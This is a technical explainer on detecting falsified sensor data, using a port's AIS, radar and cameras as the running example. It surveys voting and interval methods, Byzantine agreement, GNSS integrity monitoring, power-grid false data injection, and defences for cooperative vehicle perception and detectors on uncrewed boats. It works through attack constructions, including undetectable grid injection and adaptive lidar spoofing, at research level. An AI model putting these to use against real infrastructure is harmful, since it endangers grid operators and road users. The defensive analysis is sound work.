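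The two readings must also describe the same point at the same moment. A tanker's GNSS antenna is usually near the stern, while the radar may register the bow, and a ship moving at 10 knots covers about 50 m in ten seconds. Without corrections for these differences in position and time, the test would flag ships that report their true positions.

An alarm does not show which source is wrong. The difference is the same whether AIS reads 60 m too low or radar reads 60 m too high. Computers that set their clocks over the internet have the same problem. In *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices*, Reilly, Stenn and Sibold (2019) advise operators that it is hard to know which of two disagreeing time sources is right without outside information. For the port, that information could be a valid signature, a quality score or a third source.

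### The median and overlapping ranges

With three sources, the software can use the median, which is the middle reading. Suppose three thermometers read 17.8, 18.1 and 21.9 °C, and the last is false. The average is 19.3 °C and the median is 18.1 °C. If the false reading were 40 °C, the average would rise to 25.3 °C, but the median would stay the same.

This also works with more readings. Among 2f + 1 readings, f + 1 are at or below the median. If at most f are false, at least one of those f + 1 is honest, and the same is true of the readings at or above the median. The median therefore lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. The attacker can still choose where in that range it falls, and so has more influence when the honest thermometers disagree more. In the example, a false reading of 0 °C would make the median 17.8 °C.

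Many sensors have a known maximum error, so each reading amounts to a range that should contain the true value. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, gave a method for combining such ranges. Suppose four sensors measure a tanker's distance from the quay and report [100, 110], [104, 114], [106, 112] and [150, 160] metres. The software allows for one false sensor, so it looks for distances that at least three ranges contain:

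| Distance | Number of ranges that contain it |
|---|---|
| 100 to 104 m | 1 |
| 104 to 106 m | 2 |
| 106 to 110 m | 3 |
| 110 to 112 m | 2 |
| 112 to 114 m | 1 |
| 150 to 160 m | 1 |

The result is [106, 110]. At least three ranges are genuine and contain the true distance, so that distance must lie where at least three ranges overlap. The fourth range does not overlap the result, so the software can also identify it as false.

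A small change in one range can make the result jump. Rushby (2002) describes this weakness in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, which also uses a computer-checked proof to confirm that the method never excludes the true value if at most f sensors are false. For example, if the fourth range shifts by 10 cm, from [112.1, 122.1] to [112, 122], three ranges now share the point 112. The method returns everything from the lowest to the highest distance that three ranges contain, so the result changes from [106, 110] to [106, 112]. Rushby warns that such a jump could jolt the machinery that the software controls.

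He recommends an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier. With one false sensor allowed, it gives the range from the second-highest lower end to the second-lowest upper end. For the original four ranges this is [106, 112], which is 2 m wider than necessary, but the result stays the same while the fourth range moves.

A false sensor can also make the result less precise by reporting a very wide range. Suppose two correct sensors report distances of 100 to 110 m and 109 to 119 m, and a false one reports 0 to 1000 m. Every distance from 100 to 119 m is in at least two of the three ranges, so the result is 19 m wide, nearly twice the width of either correct range. Marzullo showed that with four sensors, one of them false, the result is never wider than the widest correct range. Three sensors are enough if the software rejects any range wider than that type of sensor should report.

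The software then has to decide based on a range instead of a single number. In Marzullo's example of a chemical reactor, the relief valve should open if any pressure in the range is too high, because opening it unnecessarily does less harm than an explosion. A catalyst that is dangerous at low pressure should go in only if every pressure in the range is high enough.

### How many sources are enough

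The number of sources needed depends on what the system has to do when f of them are false.

| Task | Sources needed | With one false source | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a conflict | f + 1 | 2 | Honest sources are accurate, and the false value differs from the truth by more than the test's limit |
| Outvote the false sources | 2f + 1 | 3 | Honest sources are accurate, and one program receives every reading |
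| Reach agreement between separate parties | 3f + 1 | 4 | Messages are unsigned, always arrive and have a known sender |

If at most f sources are falsified, at least one of any f + 1 sources is not, and its reading will differ from the others if they all give the same false value. Detecting that disagreement is enough for a system that can safely stop and call a person, but it also lets an attacker who controls one source stop the system at will.

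With 2f + 1 sources, most are honest, so the median and Marzullo's method both work. The extra f sources in the last row are needed when several parties receive the data separately and must act alike, because a false source can then send them different readings.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who must all attack or all retreat, although some are traitors. In a version for the port, a wind gauge reports separately to the tug scheduler and to harbour control, which must both treat the harbour as open or both treat it as closed. Suppose the scheduler receives "open" from the gauge, but harbour control tells it that the gauge reported "closed". Either the gauge sent different reports or harbour control is misreporting what it received, and the scheduler can't tell which. If harbour control is misreporting, the scheduler should follow the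 gauge, and because it can't tell the two cases apart, it has to follow the gauge in both. Harbour control has to follow the gauge for the same reason. If the gauge did send different reports, the scheduler then treats the harbour as open while harbour control treats it as closed.

Adding a fourth party solves this. Three parties now receive the gauge's report, and each passes on what it received to the other two, so each has three versions and takes the majority. If the gauge reports correctly and one receiver passes on false versions, the other two receivers still have two correct versions each. If the false reports come from the gauge instead, all three receivers accurately pass on what they received, so they have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

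Requiring only approximate agreement does not reduce the number needed. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two thirds of their number to be loyal. Unforgeable signatures do help, because they let the generals reach agreement however many are traitors. At the port, harbour control could show the scheduler the gauge's signed "closed", and both would know that the gauge had contradicted itself. A simpler solution for the port is to let one program decide whether the harbour is open and have the others obey it. This makes 2f + 1 sources enough, but that program becomes a target itself.

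All these counts depend on an assumed value of f. If three of the four distance sensors falsely reported [150, 160], Marzullo's method would return that range and identify the only honest sensor as the false one. If two did so, no distance would be in three ranges, and the method would return nothing. The operator would then at least know that the assumption of one false sensor was wrong. Extra sources also don't protect against a common cause of false readings. Reilly and colleagues recommend at least four independent time sources, but warn that an attacker who controls the network may be able to falsify the time from all of them.

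Sources can split evenly between two values even when none of them is false. In June 2015, timekeepers added a leap second to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. Some time servers added it at once, while others spread it over several hours. Reilly and colleagues report that many computers had two sources of each kind and could not determine the correct time. An inventory should therefore record how each source defines the quantity it reports, especially if the definitions differ only rarely.

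### Quantities that change over time

The counts so far assume that all the sources measure the same thing at the same moment. A ship's position and speed are related, so a system that models this relationship can also use readings from different moments and different kinds of sensor. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many false sensors such a system can tolerate.

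Take any two different states in which the ship could have started. To recover the true one from T rounds of readings when up to q sensors are false, more than 2q sensors must respond differently to the two states at some point in those rounds. If only 2q did, the attacker could falsify half of them to make the first state look like the second, or the other half to make the second look like the first. The readings could be identical in the two cases. In symbols, the condition is:

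|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q, for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between the two starting states. The matrix A turns each state into the next, C turns a state into sensor readings, and supp is the list of sensors whose readings differ. The vertical bars mean the number of sensors on the combined list.

Suppose three sensors measure a ship's position along a channel, and the ship moves at a constant but unknown speed. Any two different starting states of position and speed produce different positions in at least one of two rounds, and all three sensors can register the difference. Since 3 is more than 2 × 1, the system can correct one false sensor. If a speed sensor replaces one of the position sensors, only the two remaining position sensors can distinguish starting states that differ only in position. Since 2 is not more than 2 × 1, the system can no longer correct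 even one false sensor.

Fawzi and colleagues also show that a system can only correct for false readings from fewer than half of its sensors, no matter how long it collects readings. Collecting more rounds of readings than there are unknowns does not increase the number of sensors it can correct for. Their ideal method finds the true state by looking for the smallest set of sensors that, if false, would explain all the readings. This takes too much computation for large systems, so they also propose a faster method that may correct for fewer sensors.

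Their result holds whatever values the false readings take, but it assumes that the system's behaviour is linear and exactly known, that readings from uncompromised sensors have no noise, and that the attacker keeps to the same sensors. The last assumption is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. The no-noise assumption is less realistic, and *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends this line of work to noisy measurements.

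### How a GNSS receiver checks its satellites

A GNSS receiver has an internal check of this type, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver measures its apparent distance from each satellite. It needs four satellites to compute a position because it must solve for four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error.

When a satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to exactly four satellites, some combination of position and clock error always fits the distances, even if one is wrong. A fifth distance provides a check, because it should agree with the position computed from the other four. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) combines the differences between the measured and expected distances into one number and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. In aviation, engineers set the limit so that a false alarm has a probability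 of one in 15,000.

With five satellites, a receiver can detect a fault but can't identify the bad signal, because whichever satellite it leaves out, the remaining four fit perfectly. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and test the remaining five. Only the set without the bad satellite passes, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and continue. An aircraft's barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in either case. The satellites must also be well spread across the sky, or a large position error could leave only a small residual.

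The receiver therefore also computes the radius of the largest position error that could occur without an alarm. It compares this radius with a limit that depends on the stage of flight, from 2 nautical miles en route to 0.3 near the final approach. If the radius exceeds the limit, RAIM is unavailable, even if the position is correct. The port's comparison of AIS with radar would benefit from a similar figure, since "no conflict" means little unless readers know how large an error the comparison could have missed.

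Aviation receivers generally use RAIM to handle one bad satellite at a time, because satellites usually fail separately. RAIM does not detect the complete set of matching forged signals described earlier. The attacker chooses the distances that a receiver at the false position would measure, so the residuals stay small whether the set has five satellites or twelve. The receiver's protection radius is also meaningless in that case, because its calculation assumes at most one fault.

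### False data injection

The same weakness affects the software that monitors power grids. A control centre receives readings from meters across the network and estimates the network's state, such as the power flowing along each line. It uses more meters than the estimate needs, so it can check the extra readings for signs of a faulty meter. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) shows how an attacker can change the estimate by any amount without changing the result of this check.

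In the simplified linear model they used, m meters measure a state with n unknowns:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknowns, z the list of readings and e the meters' errors. Each row of the matrix H gives what one meter would read in any state. The software computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to precise meters:

x̂ = Kz, where K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

W is a table of weights, where each meter's weight is 1 divided by that meter's variance. Multiplying out the formula shows that KH is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The software then calculates the residuals, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if their combined size is too large.

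The attacker picks the error c that the estimate should have and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is:

K(z + Hc) = Kz + KHc = x̂ + c

The new residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by c, but the residuals are the same as before, so the false readings pass the test if the original ones did. No residual test of this kind can detect the change, however strict its limit, because the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the true state had changed by c.

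In a small example, one meter measures town A's demand, a second measures town B's, and a third measures the total supplied to both. The matrix H has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and each meter has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts (MW). The test adds up the squared residuals, each divided by the meter's variance. If the errors are normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, which here is three meters minus two unknowns, or one. A limit of 3.84 gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time. With two sources and one unknown, as with AIS and radar, the sum would be the square of the scaled difference between them.

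| | Honest readings | One meter altered | Two meters altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter for town A | 50 MW | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| Meter for town B | 31 MW | 31 MW | 11 MW |
| Meter for the total | 78 MW | 78 MW | 78 MW |
| Estimate for A | 49 MW | 62.3 MW | 69 MW |
| Estimate for B | 30 MW | 23.3 MW | 10 MW |
| Test result | 0.75, pass | 44.1, alarm | 0.75, pass |

In the last column, the attacker chose c = (20, −20). Then Hc = (20, −20, 0), so the attacker doesn't need to change the total meter's reading. In the control room, 20 MW of demand appears to move from town B to town A, with no sign of a problem. In the middle column, the test detects the false reading, but all three residuals have the same size, so the software can't identify which meter is wrong.

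With more meters, the software usually removes the one with the largest residual and repeats the test. Liu and colleagues explain that this works for unrelated errors but can fail for coordinated ones, which may give a genuine meter the largest residual. The software would then discard good data, much as Apollo's filter rejected its lidar during the FusionRipper attack.

An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an undetectable attack. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. The rule also applies approximately to satellite navigation. A receiver with nine satellites and four unknowns has m − n = 5, so an attacker who could alter any six distances could always find a consistent false solution, because the three unaltered distances can't determine four unknowns.

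An attacker on a power grid often needs to alter only a few meters, because each meter's reading depends on only a few unknowns. In a standard test network with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one unknown by altering only 10 meters. On an ordinary PC, they needed about a tenth of a second to find some attack that altered at most four meters.

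The attack is harder to carry out than these simulations may suggest. The attacker has to know H, which depends on how the lines are connected and on their electrical properties. Operators change the connections for daily maintenance and after breakdowns, and usually only control centres have the current layout. Many meters are in guarded substations. The researchers also point out that an experienced operator might notice an implausible picture, and that their linear model is inaccurate for large grids. Later research has tried to remove two of these obstacles. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) considers the more accurate nonlinear model and an attacker who does not know the network's electrical properties.

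### Protected meters and test signals

One defense is to protect some of the meters from alteration. In the example, protecting only the meter for the total would not stop the attack in the table, because that attack doesn't change that meter's reading. If the operator protects both town meters, the attacker can't change either estimate without changing a protected reading. Protecting any two of the three meters would also work.

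In general, the protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state. Every false change c then alters what at least one protected meter should read, and if that meter still shows the true value, the attack no longer has the form Hc. This takes at least one protected meter for each unknown. Liu and colleagues cite Bobba and others, who calculated a minimum number in 2010. The test network has about one unknown per junction, so full protection would require protecting roughly 300 of its 1,122 meters. An operator who can't protect that many could start with the unknowns that affect the most dangerous decisions.

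Even then, the attacker can exploit the errors that the test tolerates. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. They found that it can inject errors even where the original attack fails, although the test's limit restricts the size of those errors. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks in which a sensor's wiring acts as an antenna and picks up interference, so the meter's hardware needs protection too.

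Another defense is to add a test signal the attacker can't predict. The operator makes small random changes to the equipment and checks whether the readings respond. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this against replay attacks in 2009, the year before researchers discovered Stuxnet.

Suppose a pump fills a tank with a floor area of 4 m², and each minute the controller randomly raises or lowers the flow by 2 litres a second. This adds or removes 120 litres over the minute, so the water level should end the minute 3 cm higher or lower than it would have at the normal flow. A recording from the day before reflects a different random sequence, which would match the new one by chance half the time in any one minute, but only once in 1,024 times over ten minutes. This check works only if the level gauge is precise enough to show the change and the process can tolerate it.

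Power grid operators can use a related defence against false data injection. Some lines have devices that can slightly change the lines' electrical properties, which changes the matrix H. If operators adjust these devices at unpredictable times, an attack calculated from the old matrix will usually leave a residual under the new one.

Both methods depend on keeping the changes secret until the readings have arrived. An attacker who can see the controller's commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate the correct response and add it to the false readings. Malicious software on the control equipment, like that at Natanz, would be well placed to do this. The computer that chooses the test signal and checks the response should therefore be separate from the one that controls the pump, and it should receive the gauge's readings over its own connection. Test signals also require something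 the port can control, such as the speed of a pump, so the port can't use them to check reported values for the wind or an approaching tanker.

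## Comparing what different kinds of sensor detect

Many sensors report objects instead of a single quantity, and each kind uses a different format. For a tanker approaching the port, AIS gives a latitude and longitude, the radar gives a distance and bearing from its antenna, and a camera on the quay would give a rectangle of pixels. Before comparing these reports, the software has to convert them into shared coordinates, work out which ones describe the same ship, and decide which sensors should have detected it.

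### Converting and matching

A radar range and bearing are easy to convert into a position. An echo 2,000 m away on a bearing of 60° lies 1,732 m east and 1,000 m north of the antenna. For the camera, the software can use a homography, a table of nine numbers that maps points on one flat surface to points on another, here from the sea to the image. It works only for points at the waterline, because higher parts of a ship are not on the surface of the sea.

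A camera measures direction much better than distance. Suppose it stands 20 m above the water and each pixel covers 0.0003 radians. For a ship 500 m away, a one-pixel vertical error changes the estimated distance by about 4 m. At 2,000 m, the same error changes it by 60 m, while a one-pixel sideways error shifts the estimated position by only 0.6 m. Software that compares the camera's estimate with another sensor's should therefore tolerate larger differences along the camera's line of sight than across it.

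Matching AIS reports to radar echoes can go wrong even when none of the data is falsified. Suppose AIS reports two ships in the channel at 950 and 1,040 m from the breakwater, and radar shows echoes at 1,000 and 1,100 m. If the software matches the closest pair first, 1,040 with 1,000, it must then pair 950 with 1,100. That difference of 150 m exceeds the 81 m limit used earlier and sets off an alarm. Pairing the ships in order gives differences of 50 and 60 m, which both pass. The software should therefore choose the set of pairs with the smallest total difference. An attacker can still interfere by placing a false AIS position closer to a genuine echo than the real ship's report is. The software may then match the echo to the false position and leave the real ship without a match.

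Once the software has paired two reports, it can compare size and motion as well as position. AIS messages include a ship's length and width. If a message describes a 250 m tanker and the echo is the size of a buoy, the two conflict even if their positions match. If a ship reports a speed of 10 knots, its echo should move about 310 m in a minute.

### When a missing detection is evidence

If AIS reports a ship and the radar shows nothing there, the ship may not exist. How strongly the missing echo supports that conclusion depends on whether the radar would have detected a real ship in that position. Here are some invented figures:

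| Reported ship | Chance of no echo if it is there | Chance of no echo if it is not | Likelihood ratio for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tanker in clear view | 2% | 98% | 49 |
| Small wooden boat in clear view | 60% | 98% | 1.6 |
| Any ship hidden behind a container ship | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The middle column is below 100 per cent in clear view because waves or birds sometimes cause an echo by chance. A missing echo is no evidence either way for the hidden ship or for one beyond the radar's range. A rule that treated every missing echo as suspicious would flag ships with accurate reports whenever a larger ship passed in front of them.

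The software needs a map of what each sensor can currently detect. The map changes as ships move, and fog and darkness reduce what the camera can detect. An attacker who knows the map can place false ships where no other sensor could detect a real one.

A missing AIS report is usually weaker evidence that a vessel is absent than a missing radar echo is. Many small boats carry no transponder and warships often don't transmit, so an echo without an AIS report may well be a real vessel.

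### Three checks on an uncrewed boat

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) combined these comparisons in a system for remote operators of uncrewed vessels. They used camera video and images of the AIS, radar and chart displays from the University of Plymouth's uncrewed boat *Bauza*, recorded off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. A separate object detector for each source finds contacts (possible vessels or other objects) and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1.

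Three checks then adjust that confidence:

1. Multisensor validation looks for a matching contact in the other sources, if they should have one.
2. Position validation tests whether the matched contacts are close enough together, using a homography to compare camera and radar.
3. Metadata validation compares the size in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A classifier trained on such pairs decides whether the match is plausible.

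Each check adds a fixed amount to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails:

final score = initial confidence ± δ₁ ± δ₂ ± δ₃, kept between 0 and 1

Suppose a false AIS contact starts with a score of 0.80, and each of three checks adds or subtracts a δ of 0.2. If the contact fails all three, its score falls to 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. If it passes all three, its score rises to 1.40, which the system caps at 1. The system shows the operator this score and does not block the contact.

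Walter and colleagues measured performance by mean squared error, where lower is better. This is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

| Experiment | Detectors alone | With the three checks | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | |
| 2. Altered pixels that create false AIS and radar contacts | 0.50 | 0.32 | JPEG compression 0.20; added noise 0.50 |
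| 3. A patch that creates a false camera contact | 0.25 | 0.00 | Training on such patches 0.20 |
| 4. One false AIS or radar signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | |
| 4. Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | |
| 4. Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | |

The first experiment used 300 scenes without an attack. The checks improved the average score of genuine contacts, but the errors became more spread out, which suggests that some genuine contacts lost confidence because they had no match.

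In the second experiment, a search algorithm altered the images until the AIS and radar detectors found contacts that did not exist. Ordinary JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from an image, reduced the error more than Walter and colleagues' three checks did. They object that compression gave more variable results and can erase small, distant vessels, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

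The third attack affected only the camera, and the checks rejected every false contact, probably because nothing in the AIS or radar data matched it. They also rejected a single false AIS or radar signal every time, which is the source of the paper's claim of "up to" a 100 per cent reduction in loss from spoofing. With three false signals, however, the false contacts kept an average score of 0.69, compared with 0.80 without the checks. The researchers suggest that more false signals give the checks more information, and the error did fall between three signals and five. But it rose much more between one signal and three, perhaps because false AIS and radar contacts confirmed one another.

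The metadata check is meant to catch this kind of attack. In the researchers' example, an attacker sends a false AIS message that places an oil tanker at the position of a buoy, so that the radar shows an echo there. The buoy's echo is too small for a tanker. But the attacker also chooses the dimensions in the AIS message, so they could describe a small boat instead. That would still be enough to make another vessel change course.

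### What the score does not mean

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 80 per cent of contacts scored 0.80 are real. Adding fixed amounts to a score does not ensure this. Developers choose the amounts, and Walter and colleagues suggest that they penalise some kinds of behaviour more than others.

The same penalty also implies different strengths of evidence depending on the starting probability. Lowering a probability from 0.80 to 0.60 changes the odds from 4 to 1.5, so the failed check would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 against the contact. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.10 requires a ratio of about 3.9. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0 would treat the failed check as proof that the contact is false.

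The order of the checks may matter too. The paper's formula limits only the final total to the range from 0 to 1, but its step-by-step algorithm limits the running total after every check. If each check again adds or subtracts 0.2, a contact that starts at 0.80, passes two checks and fails the third would score 1.00 by the formula and 0.80 by the algorithm. A developer who wanted a probability could instead measure how often real and false contacts fail each combination of checks, then apply Bayes' rule.

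### Vehicles that share what they see

Connected cars can compare detections with other cars as well as across their own sensors. In cooperative perception, nearby vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from it. A participant who sends false data can make another car brake for a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because the attacker's car is a legitimate participant with a valid key.

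*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence based on maps of free space. Each car marks the road around it as occupied where lidar points show an object, free where the laser reached the ground unobstructed, and unknown where something blocks the view or the distance exceeds about 50 m. The cars exchange these maps, and each one merges them, giving priority to its own. It then checks its list of detected objects against the merged map. A detected object in free space may be fabricated, and an occupied space with no detected object may contain a vehicle that someone has hidden. Unknown space triggers neither alarm, so a missing detection counts as evidence only where a car had a clear view.

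The maps also have to describe the same moment, so each car estimates how objects are moving and adjusts their positions to a common time. In simulations with timing errors but without this correction, the system detected 35 per cent of invented objects and 15 per cent of missing ones, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. With the correction, it detected about 60 per cent of invented objects and 40 per cent of missing ones.

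The abstract reports that the defence detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent, but the paper's breakdown by type of attack gives detection rates of 81 to 84 per cent and false alarm rates of 2 to 6 per cent. Pedestrians were harder because they take up so little space on the map. The system caught 78 per cent of invented pedestrians, with a false alarm rate of 14.5 per cent.

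At least one honest car has to see the place in question. In the simulated scenes, honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 m of the victim and 99.9 per cent within 10 m. Those scenes had three to five connected cars, however, and on a quiet road the attacker may be the only other connected car near the victim.

The researchers also tested the system on recordings from three real cars at a test track in Michigan. In one scene, a false vehicle appeared in the blind spot of a car that was turning right. Unfalsified sensor data from another car showed that the space was empty, which exposed the false vehicle when it was still 15 m from the turning car. Across the eight recorded scenes, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

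### Shifts too small for the map

An attacker can make a real vehicle appear slightly out of place, without inventing or hiding anything. A later study involving two of the same researchers, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), shifted the apparent position of a neighbouring car by at most 0.5 m in each of three successive scans. The shifted outline still overlapped the real car, so hardly any of it lay in free space. The free-space maps detected only 5 to 13 per cent of these attacks at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the other defences tested did no better.

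A shift of half a metre matters because later stages amplify it. The tracker's error grew to about 1.4 m over the three scans, and the prediction module extended this to roughly 3 to 5 m in the neighbour's expected path. In simulated data, the victim's software then predicted in 19 to 50 per cent of cases that the neighbour would come within 3 m, depending on the model and on what the attacker knew. In recordings from real vehicles, this happened in only 7 to 11 per cent of cases. In a driving simulator, the victim braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs.

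Their own defence, PoseGuard, examines each nearby object separately. It first selects objects whose predicted path comes close to the car's own, then checks whether the shared picture of each one matches what the car's own sensors detect. Where they differ, it compares the data that the vehicles sent about the small area around that object. Checking small areas matters because the attack changes less than 0.3 per cent of the shared map, too little to show up in an average over the whole map.

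PoseGuard caught 58 to 84 per cent of the gradual attacks in simulated data at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, but only about half in real recordings. These figures cover only its last stage and assume that the first two stages selected the right object. PoseGuard mainly detects that the attacker has amplified the false data to outweigh honest cars' data. In tests on single scans, detection fell to between 9 and 15 per cent when the attacker did not amplify it. These attacks were less effective but still moved the car close to the chosen position in 42 to 68 per cent of cases.

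The shifts all point the same way, so a cumulative test like the one for the anchored tanker could detect them, but it might be too slow. Lidar commonly scans about ten times a second, so three scans take less than a third of a second. A test that needed ten readings would give its alarm after the car had started to brake.

Other defences compare each car's own detections with the shared ones. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) scores the disagreement between the two, and a high score suggests that a contributor is malicious. A car can make this comparison only for objects it can see itself, so it cannot check reports of the objects outside its view that data sharing is meant to reveal.

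### Early and late fusion

Systems can combine sources at different stages. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before looking for objects. In late fusion, each source produces its own list of objects and the system merges the lists. Intermediate fusion merges features, the partly processed numbers inside a neural network. Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured how often an attacker succeeded against cars that shared data at each stage:

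| What the cars share | Inventing a vehicle | Hiding a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points (early) | 86% | 87% |
| Features (intermediate) | 90% | 99% |
| Lists of objects (late) | 99% | 0.3% |

With late fusion, an attacker can add a false vehicle to the merged list but cannot hide a real one as long as an uncompromised car reports it. This result depends on the merging rule, which accepted any object that one car reported. If the rule had required two cars to agree, a lone attacker could not have added a false vehicle, but the system would have missed any real vehicle that only one car could see.

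Late fusion keeps the separate lists, so the software can compare them. The system on the *Bauza* works this way. Early fusion can find faint objects that no single source would reveal, but once a model has merged the data, its output may not show that the sources disagreed. A designer can use early fusion for detection and still run a separate detector on each source as a check.

Separate lists of the objects each sensor detects will still agree if an attacker deceives every sensor at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied an attack that makes a camera and a lidar report the same nonexistent object. They used 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian and a matching cluster of lidar points into each scene, 20 to 40 m ahead of the vehicle. The picture and the cluster had to line up when the software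 projected the lidar points onto the camera image.

An attempt counted as successful if the detector found the right kind of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

| Inserted object | Successes | Rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Total | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan edited recorded data to contain what two successful attacks on the sensors would produce, rather than physically attacking a vehicle, so the 85.5 per cent figure assumes that both attacks worked. On the road, an attacker would need to know how the car aligns its camera with its lidar, deliver both false signals within the same scan, which lasts about a tenth of a second, and keep adjusting them as the car moved.

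The experiment also doesn't show whether deceiving both sensors was necessary, because Khan and Hasan report no test with only the false lidar points or only the false picture. They describe their system as early fusion, but its detector was PointPillars, which finds objects in lidar data. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), their survey with Tariqul Islam of 48 studies, groups PointPillars with lidar-only systems. The false lidar points alone may therefore have been enough. Because the inserted objects came from real recordings, a good detector should recognise most of them anyway.

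The results come from separate scenes, so they do not show whether a car would brake. In their survey of vehicle attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues treat a false detection as dependable only if it appears in at least 90 per cent of successive scans, although a tracker can fill some gaps. The experiment did not measure how consistently false detections appeared across scans. It does support the narrower claim that agreement between a camera and a lidar gives no protection if the attacker controls what both report.

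### Shadows and movement

Some checks test whether an object behaves like a solid body. A real car blocks laser light, so a lidar should record hardly any points behind it. CARLO, a defence against lidar spoofing, measures how much of a detected object's volume the laser appears to have passed through. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested it against their own attack on shared lidar data, and it caught 77.7 per cent of the false vehicles with a false alarm rate of 3.9 per cent.

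The attacker can adapt, however. When the researchers kept the share of laser points that passed through the false car's surface below 30 per cent, CARLO caught 63.8 per cent of the false cars and its false alarms rose to 14.7 per cent. When no points passed through, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70 per cent of the time. These attackers could calculate a convincing shadow because they could edit their own lidar data before sending it, which gave them much more control than someone who shines a laser at another car's sensor.

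A shadow check might have exposed the cross-modal phantoms. Khan and Hasan describe the altered scan as the real points plus the false ones, so any real points behind the phantom would have remained. They did not test a defence.

Another defence, LIFE, checks whether the camera and the lidar detect the same objects. In the same comparison, it caught about 80 per cent of false vehicles, but its false alarm rate was 26 per cent because either sensor may miss a distant object. A false object that appears in both sensors' data would pass this check.

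Tracking objects over time can help expose a false one, because it has to remain plausible as everything around it moves. If a false ship is reported behind a container ship, the lack of a radar echo is not suspicious, because the container ship would block the radar. But the container ship will eventually move away, and if the false ship is still reported in the open, the missing echo becomes strong evidence that it isn't there. Checking only that an object moves smoothly is a weaker test, because an attacker who sends false data continuously can make the track smooth.

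Persistent disagreement can also reveal a vehicle that sends false reports about a single object, which would barely lower a reputation score based on all its reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) therefore identifies suspicious vehicle-object pairs by where disagreements occur and how long they last, before updating trust in the vehicle.

That method does not cover a vehicle that falsely claims an object was outside its field of view. Such a claim would excuse the vehicle from reporting the object, so the missing report would no longer count as evidence. The port can avoid this problem with its own radar and camera because it knows their positions and which ships are in the way, and can calculate what they are able to detect. For a sensor on someone else's ship, the port would have to rely on the position and direction that the ship reports.

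## Finding out whether the sources are independent

When a second source agrees with the port's radar, the agreement is weaker evidence if both could be wrong for the same reason. Sources are independent if their errors are unrelated. Their readings can still rise and fall together, as those of two good thermometers do because both follow the air temperature.

Suppose the port has three sources that can each raise an alarm when a tanker drags its anchor. Each detects a real case with a probability of 0.95 and raises a false alarm with a probability of 0.05. The tanker is dragging in 1 per cent of the hours checked. All three sources now raise an alarm. If they are independent:

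- Probability of three alarms if the tanker is dragging: 0.95³ = 0.857
- Probability of three alarms if it is not: 0.05³ = 0.000125
- Likelihood ratio: 0.857 ÷ 0.000125 = about 6,860
- Posterior odds: 1 to 99, times 6,860, gives about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6 per cent

Now suppose that a tenth of each source's false alarms come from a common cause that sets off all three, such as a false GNSS signal. The common cause has a probability of 0.005, and each source has a 0.045 probability of a separate false alarm. The probability of three false alarms together is then 0.005 + 0.045³, or about 0.0051, which is about 40 times as high as before. The likelihood ratio falls to 168 and the answer to about 63 per cent. Testing the sources one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each is individually as reliable as before.

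| Sources, all in alarm | Probability if independent | Probability with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 78% | 56% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 63% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 55% |

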